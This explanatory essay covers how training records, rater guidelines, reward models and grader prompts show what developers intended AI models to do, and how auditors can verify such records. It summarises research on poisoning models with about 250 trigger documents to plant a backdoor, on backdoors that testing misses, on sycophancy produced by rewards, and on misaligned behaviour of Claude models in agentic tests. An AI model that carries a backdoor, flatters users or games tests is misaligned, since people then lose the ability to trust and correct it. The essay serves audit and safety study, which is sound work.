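# What training data and rater guidelines can reveal about an AI model's intended behavior

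## Training records, rater guidelines and intended behavior

A model specification is a document that describes how an AI developer wants its model to behave, including which requests it should refuse, whose instructions come first when two conflict, and what tone it should take. OpenAI has published one since 2024 and calls it the Model Spec. Anthropic calls its counterpart for the Claude models a constitution. Publishing such a document does not in itself change a model, which the developer shapes by training it on sample answers, ratings and automatic scores. Training leaves records, including the instructions that paid workers followed when they rated the model's answers. Outsiders seldom see these records. An auditor (a person or body outside the developer that checks its claims) might well ask for them, and whether the request is worthwhile depends on what the records contain.

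### From text predictor to assistant

A chat model begins as a base model, a network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A base model continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant.

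The standard training recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe in enough detail to list the records each step produced.

OpenAI began fine-tuning InstructGPT by training it to imitate human-written answers. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to write exemplary answers to prompts. Some prompts came from customers and others from the contractors. Supervised fine-tuning then trained the model to predict those answers token by token, as it had earlier predicted ordinary text. The record from this step is the fine-tuning data, a file of prompts with the responses the model should imitate. InstructGPT's file covered about 13,000 prompts. The developer holds this data, and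 the staffing firm that supplied the writers may have a copy.

People write fewer of these answers now. Lambert reports that large machine-written datasets work best on most tasks. Anthropic has Claude generate conversations, responses in line with the constitution, and rankings of possible responses, all for training later models. Contractors may never have seen such examples, in which case the developer is the only party to ask about them.

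InstructGPT's contractors next ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and preference data consists of such pairs. Raters often record more than the winner. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale for strength of preference and room for notes, although training used only which response won. An auditor with the raw ratings therefore has more information than the training algorithm used.

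The contractors ranked using detailed instructions as well as their own taste. OpenAI's staff wrote the instructions for each task, trained the contractors to use them and answered questions in a shared chat room. These written instructions are the rater guidelines, though some of the guidance may be elsewhere, such as in the chat room. The developer, staffing firm and contractors all need the guidelines to do the work, so several parties have copies. Developers have published a few sets, and others have leaked.

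In Lambert's account of buying preference data, the developer and vendor settle a contract and then agree on instructions with many corner cases and priorities. The data typically arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because their quality is poor. Some purchased data is never used in a final model. Because the developer trains on fewer records than it pays for, an auditor would need to know which ones went into the training run.

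### Turning comparisons into scores

Preference data covers only the responses that raters happened to compare. To score new ones, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, usually a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, r, for any prompt and response. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the scores of two responses to the chance that a rater picks one over the other:

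P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story. Response A opens with a compliment and then lists the faults, while response B only lists the faults. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.8, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 73 percent, which means that about 73 raters in 100 should pick the response with the compliment. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.8 and 100.8 would give the same result, and a single score can't be interpreted by itself.

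Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the differences in its scores match the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

The score combines everything the raters responded to. A score of 1.8 doesn't show how much the compliment contributed compared with the answer's clarity or length. To measure the effect of a compliment, an auditor has to run the reward model on pairs of responses that are otherwise identical, which requires access from the developer or whoever built the reward model. Some models are trained without a reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect whether a text was in a model's training data, explains that direct preference optimization trains the language model directly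 on the chosen and rejected responses. An auditor of a model trained only this way has the pairs but no scores.

### When the model writes its own examples

The last step of InstructGPT's training was reinforcement learning. The model generated a response to each prompt, the reward model scored the response, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step.

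An algorithm that pursued the score alone could end up with odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a response y, training tries to raise the average of

r(y) − β · log(p_new(y) / p_start(y))

where p is the probability that the model writes y, before and after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, p_new(y) is proportional to p_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Take the two comments on the short story, let them be equally likely at the start, and set β at 0.2. A score difference of 1 then makes the complimentary response exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the plain one. Real training runs stop somewhere short of the optimum, and β varies, but the direction is clear enough: raters who split 73 to 27 can produce a model that pays the compliment nearly every time. Somebody who read only the ratings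 would see a mild preference.

Reinforcement learning also changes what "training data" means. The text for fine-tuning exists before training starts, and an auditor can read it. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way of grading attempts, and the model produces its own examples during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, used only the prompts from a public preference dataset called HH-RLHF for this stage, not the chosen and rejected responses. A reward model from another group scored the new model's attempts. An auditor who received HH-RLHF as "the preference data" could read every rating in it and learn nothing about what this stage rewarded, because the scores depended on the ratings used to train the reward model.

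Developers also use graders other than reward models. When a task has a checkable answer, a program can compare the result with the known solution or check whether "the tests pass", as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it. For open-ended tasks, an AI system can grade against written criteria that developers supply. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt in medicine and science, and labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Judgments on those criteria then served as the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such rubrics, also describes using them alongside automatic tests, for instance to penalize spurious reasoning behind a correct answer.

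Grader prompts and rubrics are useful to an auditor because they are written in plain language and applied close to the point where the score is produced. But they are incomplete, because the AI system that applies them has its own biases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but more biased. A quirk of the grader can affect many scores without appearing anywhere in its instructions. AI grading is still much cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI judgment less than a cent.

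The records to ask for from this stage are the tasks, the graders, and the logs of what the model attempted and how each attempt scored. The developer may be the only party that has the logs, if it kept them. Lambert describes recent recipes in which developers train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to learn from all of them. Each specialist can have its own tasks, graders and logs, which means more records to examine. Most companies release none of this. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, released training datasets and reinforcement learning code, so outsiders can at least practice this kind of analysis on that model.

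### Stated, rewarded and actual behavior

The phrase "intended behavior" does not distinguish between stated, rewarded and actual behavior. Stated behavior is what the developer says, publicly or internally, that the model should do. Rewarded behavior is what the training examples, ratings and graders favor, whether or not anyone meant them to. Actual behavior is what the trained model does when people use it.

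Rater guidelines and training data can differ from the behavior a developer intends. In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a specification with a rule against flattery. The team that writes the rater guidelines worries that the assistant will seem cold, so it asks for responses that are "appropriately warm" without defining "appropriately". Raters tend to pick the response that opens with a compliment. The reward model learns to score compliments highly, and the finished model praises short stories even when they are bad.

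Lambert lists sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, among the biases that developers often fail to cover in the criteria they give raters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the Spec's rules on honesty and warmth can conflict, and explains that the Spec resolves this by requiring the model to be polite without telling white lies. A rater whose instructions contain only the word "warm" has no such rule for resolving the conflict.

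| Record | Who usually holds it | What it would contain in the flattery case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The public; the developer may have a fuller internal version | A rule against flattery |
| Rater guidelines | Developer, staffing firm, contractors | "Appropriately warm", with no limit on praise |
| Fine-tuning data | Developer, sometimes the staffing firm | Possibly nothing unusual |
| Preference data | Developer, sometimes the staffing firm | More wins than losses for responses with compliments |
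| Reward model | Developer, or the outside group that built it | A higher score for the same answer with praise added |
| Grader prompts, rubrics, test programs | Developer | Perhaps a criterion for tone and none for flattery |
| Logs of attempts and scores | Developer | Praise that grows more frequent as training goes on |

An auditor who compares the specification with the guidelines finds only an omission, because a careful rater could follow both documents. The evidence that raters rewarded flattery is in the preference data and the reward model. A tester can discover that the finished model flatters just by talking to it, but the records show where the flattery came from and provide some evidence about intent. If the guidelines had included the instruction "open with a compliment", the model might behave in exactly the same way, but the developer would have ordered the behavior that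 its own specification rules out.

InstructGPT had an openly acknowledged gap between its training priorities and its intended behavior. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when it conflicted with other aims. In the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

Rewarded and actual behavior can also differ even when the rewards are sound. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* examines misaligned behavior that its models showed in tests of agentic tasks, in which a model acts through software tools. Anthropic had two main hypotheses: post-training had accidentally rewarded the behavior, or the behavior came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to suppress it. It now thinks the behavior came largely from the pretrained model. At the time of Claude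 4, the great majority of its alignment training was chat data without any agentic tool use. If that is right, an auditor who searched the records for a bad reward would have found little, and the useful finding would have been the lack of training on agentic tool use. Experiments have also shown that training can change behavior outside the subject matter of the data.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its own models still depart from the Model Spec, and training records are more useful for detecting some than others. Training may lag behind a revision of the Spec, which dated records would show. Training may also inadvertently teach something inconsistent with the Spec, and the examples and graders are the obvious place to look for this. Training cannot cover every situation, and an inventory of tasks would reveal some of the gaps, but probably not those nobody has thought of. Finally, a model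 can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation, which the records would not reveal because the training outputs were correct.

People outside the companies mostly don't know what guidelines raters receive. When OpenAI announced the first Model Spec, it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and for the AI trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI describes the current Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", with humans as its main audience, and notes in it that the public version may omit details (OpenAI, 2025). Lambert points out that outsiders cannot measure whether a model's behavior matches the specification that the developer gave its annotators.

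Testing models against the published specification has become routine. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents an OpenAI test suite that measures how well models follow the Model Spec, using a small number of scenarios meant to cover as many of its assertions as possible. An outside tester can do something similar with only access to the model. Training records take far more effort to obtain and read, and several parties have reasons to withhold them. An auditor therefore needs to know which records can reveal something that the published specification and ordinary testing do not.

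## What inspection can establish in principle

The theoretical case for inspecting training records starts from the limits of testing. A tester with black-box access can send a model prompts and read its answers, but cannot see how the model works or how the developer made it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers cannot try every possible prompt, so they choose the ones they expect to matter. They can miss a backdoor, for example, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

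Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access as well, which covers documentation, training data, code, training methods and the results of the developer's own tests. Auditors can use this material to design better tests. For example, if a developer collected its ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor has a reason to test for particular social biases. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, and content related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. This is good evidence that reading the data can reveal unknown content, but weaker evidence about behavior, because a model may never repeat the hateful text in its training data.

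The same paper argues that datasets and training details can help an auditor trace a risk to a developer's deliberate choice. Documentation may also explain why the developer preferred one design to another. Black-box testing can't show either.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more doubtful about training data. They argue that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, learning algorithm and settings, and that these models can differ in accuracy, fairness and almost anything else an auditor might care about. Because of this problem, known as underspecification, they conclude that an auditor often cannot characterize a system's behavior conclusively from its training data alone.

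Access to the training procedure has the same weakness, but it can reveal a questionable objective. Cen and Alur cite Facebook's news feed, whose ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it, although the formula alone would not have shown which posts would benefit.

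Only access to the trained model provides evidence about the specific system people will use, so Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They accept that such access does not reveal the developer's reasoning, and that much of US law considers intent. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much more access to provide. Cen and Alur think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, and they worry about trade secrets, privacy and cost.

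The access an auditor needs therefore depends on whether the question is about the model's behavior or the developer's choices. Underspecification is less of a problem for an auditor who has the starting model, code and settings as well as the data, because they could in principle repeat the training and test the result, though few could afford to do so for a large model.

### How much a finding should change the auditor's mind

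Records rarely prove a suspicion. An auditor can measure the strength of a finding by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the suspicion is true divided by its probability if the suspicion is false.

In an invented example, an auditor suspects that a developer covertly trains its assistant to promote a company's products, and puts the probability at 10 percent before looking at any files. If the developer is doing this, the auditor finds a written instruction to do it 60 percent of the time, and otherwise misses it because the order was given orally or because the auditor never opened the right file. If the developer is innocent, the auditor still seems to find such an instruction 1 percent of the time, for example by coming across a proposal that managers rejected or misreading a bad example that the developer wrote for graders to penalize.

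Out of 1,000 developers under the same suspicion, 100 would be promoting products, and audits would find an instruction at 60 of them. Audits would also appear to find one at 9 of the 900 innocent developers. Since 60 of the 69 finds would be correct, a find raises the probability that a developer promotes products to about 87 percent. The other 931 audits would find nothing, but 40 of those developers would still be promoting products, so finding nothing only lowers the probability to about 4.3 percent.

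A find has a likelihood ratio of 60/1, so it multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 60. A clean audit has a ratio of 40/99, or about 0.4, so it divides the odds by only about 2.5. The table shows the results for other invented rates, with the starting probability kept at 10 percent.

| Audit | Finds an instruction if guilty | Finds one if innocent | Probability of guilt after a find | Probability of guilt after a clean audit |
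|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 1% | 87% | 4.3% |
| More false alarms | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| More thorough | 95% | 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| Developer chooses the files | 5% | 1% | 36% | 9.6% |

The risk of false alarms greatly weakens an incriminating find but barely affects a clean result. The thoroughness of the search matters mainly when the result is clean. An auditor who wants to accuse a developer should therefore concentrate on ruling out innocent explanations, while one who wants to clear a developer has to be sure that the search would have found an incriminating file.

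It therefore matters who selects the files. A guilty developer that knows where the instruction is will leave it out, so a clean audit barely changes the probability. In the last row, a find is also much weaker evidence, because a misreading is a more plausible explanation than an instruction that slipped through. But that row assumes that innocent developers hand over their misleading files as before. If they also remove anything that looks bad, and false alarms fall to 0.1 percent, a find raises the probability to about 85 percent. An unambiguous instruction is still strong evidence even when the developer picked the files.

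Developers also have little reason to volunteer files if the auditor presumes they are compliant. Cen and Alur show this by treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor keeps the starting presumption until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the auditor presumes compliance, extra files can only hurt the developer, whereas a developer presumed non-compliant has to supply enough evidence to clear itself. Their case study is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but does not specify what period an employer's historical data must cover. If auditors presume compliance, employers have an incentive to release as little data as possible. An auditor's ability to insist on particular files also depends on its legal powers.

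### Finding a few records among a million

An auditor can get around the developer's selection by drawing records at random from the whole collection. Random samples, however, are poor at turning up rare records. Suppose that 250 of a million training records promote the product. The chance of drawing at least one of them in n draws is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)^n

If about one record in 4,000 is relevant, a random sample of 1,000 has a 22 percent chance of including at least one relevant record. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 12,000 records, which at two minutes each means 400 hours of reading, or ten weeks of full-time work. A reader who recognizes only half of the relevant records would need to read about 24,000 records, which takes 800 hours, to have the same chance of finding one.

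For a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one relevant record, the random sample size must be about three divided by the share of relevant records. If 250 records are relevant, that means about 12,000 draws from a collection of one million, or 120,000 from a collection of ten million. Even a sample that contains relevant records may not reveal much. The 12,000 draws would include three of the 250 records on average, and a reviewer could easily overlook three recommendations for the same running shoe in 12,000 conversations.

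Search changes these numbers because it covers every record. An auditor who knows the product's name needs only minutes to find every record that contains it. Keyword search fails if the auditor doesn't know the name, or if the records promote the product by disparaging its competitors. Embedding search can help find records that express a similar meaning in different words. It converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then ranks the records by how close they are to an example, though the auditor has to supply a good one.

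An auditor can also have a language model read every record and flag the ones that seem to promote something. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per AI judgment, a million records would cost less than $10,000. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the model flags 90 percent of the relevant records and 1 percent of the others, or 225 relevant records and about 10,000 irrelevant ones. Reading all of them would take about 340 hours, not much less than before. But about one in 45 flagged records would be relevant, compared with one in 4,000 in the full collection, so the auditor would need to read only about 135 flagged records, in about four and a half hours, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one relevant record. The time saved depends on the false alarm rate and on how accurately people and AI systems read such data. Researchers have begun to test that accuracy.

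All of these searches require some idea of what to look for. They also work poorly for side effects of training, because the records that cause a behavior may never mention it.

A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, is a precedent for the figure of 250 records. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). They inserted documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The documents made up roughly 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training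 text.

The result shows that a share of the data far too small for random sampling to catch can change a model's behavior. But producing gibberish after a rare phrase is a simple behavior, and the researchers did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviors. Making a model recommend a brand in ordinary conversation could take many more records, since most of the other training data would teach it to answer normally.

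### Whether the files are complete

The example so far assumes that the auditor has the right million records, but a developer could hand over a million genuine records and withhold the file that contains the 250. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking that a developer used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed all the data it used. An auditor can do the first by comparing how well the model predicts the disclosed records and similar text from outside the training data, because models tend to predict text they were trained on better. The auditor can't run this test on a text they don't know about, and Shen and colleagues call it "very difficult" to check that a disclosure is complete when the auditor doesn't know what is missing.

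The developer's own list does not solve the problem. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which proposes generating training records automatically, states that documentation a model's creators write by hand is self-declared unless an outsider or a cryptographic method verifies it. Even an accurate list may cover only part of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, considers a developer that trains on a private dataset before training on the trust's data. Similarly, a developer could run an undisclosed round of fine-tuning before or after the one it documents.

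People outside the company can sometimes expose gaps in a developer's disclosures. Shen and colleagues expect that pressure to verify disclosures may have to come from consumers, data workers or vendors who know that a developer's account is wrong. If a staffing firm billed for 50,000 ratings and the developer gave the auditor only 30,000, the auditor has reason to ask about the other 20,000. The explanation may be innocent, because developers discard some of the data they buy. Billing records also don't cover examples that the developer's own models wrote.

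### Commitments and training logs

A standard cryptographic method, called a commitment, lets an auditor detect later changes to a developer's files. The developer runs the files through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to the auditor. If the developer then changes even one character, the files no longer match the fingerprint. The developer can also arrange the fingerprints of individual records in a tree, then later reveal one record and prove that it was in the original collection, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

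A commitment dates the files and fixes their content. It doesn't show that the developer trained on them, or on nothing else. Linking the files to the finished model requires proof of training data, a problem that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their procedure relies on checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training:

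1. Before training, the developer hashes every record and combines the hashes with a random number. The result is a seed that determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the records.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recomputes the seed and confirms the starting weights and the order.
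5. For a sample of records, the auditor checks whether the model's predictions improved at the checkpoint just after it supposedly trained on them.
6. The auditor retrains a few short stretches, especially suspicious ones, and compares the resulting weights with the saved checkpoints.

The seed prevents a developer from constructing an innocent-looking dataset to fit a finished model, because changing even one bit of a record produces an entirely different data order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

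The test in step 5 uses the fact that a model briefly fits recent training data especially well. For a record d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out records − loss on d

where loss is the penalty for poor predictions and held-out records are ones the model did not train on. If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, memorization is 0.2. On average the largest jump should come at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped those records or made up the checkpoint.

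The researchers tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters. Testing 1 percent of the records took about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting the retraining in step 6. The auditor needs access to the confidential data, code and weights, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

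Inspection is still weakest at finding undisclosed data. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one stretch of training, the memorization test missed the addition because it works only on records the auditor has. But the weights had moved unusually far during that stretch, and retraining it exposed the discrepancy. The smallest addition tested was nearly 25 million tokens, or 5 percent of a stretch of roughly 490 million. If each of the 250 promotional records had 1,000 tokens, they would total 250,000 tokens, about a hundredth of that addition. Choi and colleagues say their method does not address small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. A short fine-tuning run with frequent checkpoints might be easier to check, since 250 records would make up a larger part of each stretch.

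The procedure does not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't compute a seed from examples that the model hasn't written yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes the same limitation and leaves it to future research to verify that a developer did not use a given dataset.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every update to a model during training. A program on the developer's machine logs fingerprints of the batch of data and of the weights before and after each update. It signs each entry and links it to the one before, so that nobody can remove or replace an entry without breaking the chain. The system also reruns randomly chosen updates to check that the logged data produces the logged change. An auditor can then look up whether a particular text was in the training data.

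Liu and Sharma report that, in tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the largest reference run took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is low enough for regular use. But the practical version depends on the assumption that a developer with full control of the machine cannot forge, copy or alter the logging program.

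Random reruns are also better at catching repeated cheating than a single false entry. Suppose the system reruns 1 percent of updates and detects every false one it reruns. A developer that used undisclosed data in 300 updates would escape detection about 5 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a developer that used it in just one. In the GPT-2 experiment by Choi and colleagues, one update used about 490,000 tokens, enough to hold all 250 promotional records, though a single update might not change the model much. Rerunning more updates would improve the odds of detection but require more computation.

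If the log starts from an existing base model, it doesn't show how the developer trained that model. A developer that never created a seed or a log also can't add one after training, so these methods are of little help with most models already in use.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A developer that refuses to show an auditor its data or weights could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the private inputs. To prove a training run, the developer commits to the data and starting weights, writes each update as a set of equations, and proves to the auditor that it knows values that satisfy them all. *VeriLoRA* (2025) applies this to low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

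Such a proof is fast to check but very slow to produce. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one step of *VeriLoRA* takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At three minutes each, 10,000 steps would take about three weeks to prove on one processor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a faster system, for which Xia and colleagues list 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors. Both systems update only a small part of the model, so these times are a poor guide to how long proving a full post-training run would take.

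Some of these systems would let an auditor ask questions about hidden data. In ZkAudit, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the committed dataset and weights. In principle, an auditor could ask how many records contain a brand name and get a provably correct count without reading any of them. However, the published figures are for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites 328 seconds per training step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters.

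A valid proof also does not establish what the data means. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". A developer could prove that it trained on exactly one million committed records, including the 250 that promote the product. The auditor would still have to think of the right question to find them, and counting them would not show why the developer included them. The proof also covers only the training steps the developer chose to prove. To rule out later fine-tuning, the auditor must confirm that the public model has the same weights as the one in the proof. Even then, the promotion could come from hidden instructions that the developer attaches to each conversation, which are not part of the training data.

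Liang and colleagues prove how the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass. The developer then proves the model's score on those inputs. The researchers add up timings for the main components to estimate that each proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long training took. An auditor could use this method to test a secret model without worrying that the developer had substituted another one, but would learn nothing about its training data.

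## Instructions for human raters and AI graders, published and leaked

A developer's instructions to raters and AI graders show much more about what it wanted from a model than proof that it trained on certain files does, because someone had to turn a general aim such as honesty into a way of choosing between two particular answers. The instructions can settle questions that a public specification leaves open, such as how much accuracy a rater should give up for a more useful answer. Developers have published some of these instructions, mostly for older models, and journalists have obtained others.

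### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper includes a long excerpt from the rater instructions for the final evaluation, which ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. The training instructions put helpfulness first, so a reader who mistook the excerpt for them would get the training priorities backwards.

The excerpt is much more precise than a list of values. Raters should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless answer, but they should prefer the more helpful one if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes areas such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice. For example, they should prefer an answer that explains step by step how to mend a bicycle tire but gives a slightly wrong pressure over one that gives the right pressure and little else. If the question were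 about a drug dose, they should choose the accurate answer. A public commitment to being "helpful and truthful" would not settle either case, although raters using the excerpt still have to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean.

Some of InstructGPT's behavior fits the training priority better than the evaluation priority. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than that of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow an instruction even if doing so could cause harm. An auditor who had only the printed excerpt would have expected more caution. But OpenAI didn't train a second model with the priorities reversed, so it is hard to separate the effect of this one instruction from the effect of training a model to follow instructions at all.

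An order of priority matters only when the criteria conflict, and the instructions don't show how often that happened. The labels on the data give a rough idea. Contractors marked 6.9 percent of the reward model's training prompts and 0.9 percent of the fine-tuning prompts as containing sensitive content. Helpfulness can also conflict with truthfulness on ordinary topics, so the true share of conflicts could be higher.

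Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty, and raters may have come to favor hedged answers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. The researchers did not test their explanation. If it is right, an auditor could have read the instruction beforehand and found nothing wrong with it.

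Another fault probably came from a gap in the prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The evaluation instructions told raters that a good answer refutes a false premise, but Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts contained false premises. Even if the training instructions included the same rule, raters would seldom have had a chance to apply it.

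OpenAI also revised the instructions during the project. For example, it stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because they had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. To interpret a rating, an auditor therefore needs the instructions that applied when the rater made it.

Mercor, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, offers clients a sample guide called *Example RLHF guidelines*. Raters who follow it rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", which is also the order used in InstructGPT's training. The sample doesn't show that any developer adopted it, but it suggests that the order wasn't unique to InstructGPT. LAION, a nonprofit that builds open AI datasets, has published its contributors' rules in full. One of them forbids giving users information they could use for self-harm "if there is plausible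 suspicion of intent". That condition leaves room to answer a pharmacology student's question that a blanket ban on self-harm content would rule out.

### Rules that a grading model reads

InstructGPT's reward model learned about the instructions only through the raters' choices. DeepMind took a more direct approach with Sparrow, a research chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022). The researchers wrote 23 rules, including rules against claiming to have a body or a human identity. Raters received one rule at a time, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded.

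DeepMind then trained a model on these records to read a rule and a conversation and estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule. Reinforcement learning combined this estimate with a separate score for how much raters liked the answer. After training, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule still succeeded about 8 percent of the time.

An auditor with access to Sparrow's rule model could enter a rule and a borderline conversation and see how the model had learned to apply the rule. That is easier than auditing a guideline that only people read, where the auditor has to infer from thousands of ratings how the raters interpreted it.

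Anthropic replaced human raters with a language model for judgments of harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes giving the model two responses and one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and asking which response fit the principle better. The principles and the wording of the prompts were published, so this is one of the few cases in which outsiders can read an AI grader's instructions. Because people still judged helpfulness, the published principles covered only part of what training rewarded. Someone who read only the principles would have expected a more cautious model than the combined ratings favored.

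### How current specifications enter training

OpenAI had rater guidelines before it had a Model Spec. It published a sample of those it used to fine-tune ChatGPT as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which covers topics such as inappropriate requests and the "culture war". OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* acknowledged at the time that fine-tuning sometimes fell short of the company's intent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Spec reflected documentation the company already used internally.

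OpenAI meant its raters to use that draft as guidelines, but its later wording is less specific. The *Model Spec* (2025) states that OpenAI is training its models to align to the Spec's principles. This could mean that raters read the Spec, that staff convert it into shorter guides, or that an AI grader receives parts of it. OpenAI has described using the last method for its o-series reasoning models. In *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024), a grading model received the text of the relevant safety policy, which was part of the specification, and scored the models' answers against it.

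An auditor can also test OpenAI's claim in the 2025 Spec that the public version, even with some details left out, is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". An internal guide that told raters to reward white lies would contradict this claim, but one that only added rules about emojis would not.

Anthropic similarly commits to giving Claude's constitution final authority over the model's more specific guidelines, and it aims to keep those guidelines consistent with the constitution. Because Claude writes and ranks responses for training later models, the equivalent of a rater guide may be a prompt that contains a passage from the constitution and a request to compare two answers. An auditor would need to know which passage the prompt contained, because a grader given only the section on helpfulness could score an answer differently from one given the whole document.

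Most grader prompts that outsiders can read come from research papers like these. The papers show methods that developers have used, but outsiders usually can't tell which prompts a developer used to grade the model it now sells.

### Project Lily

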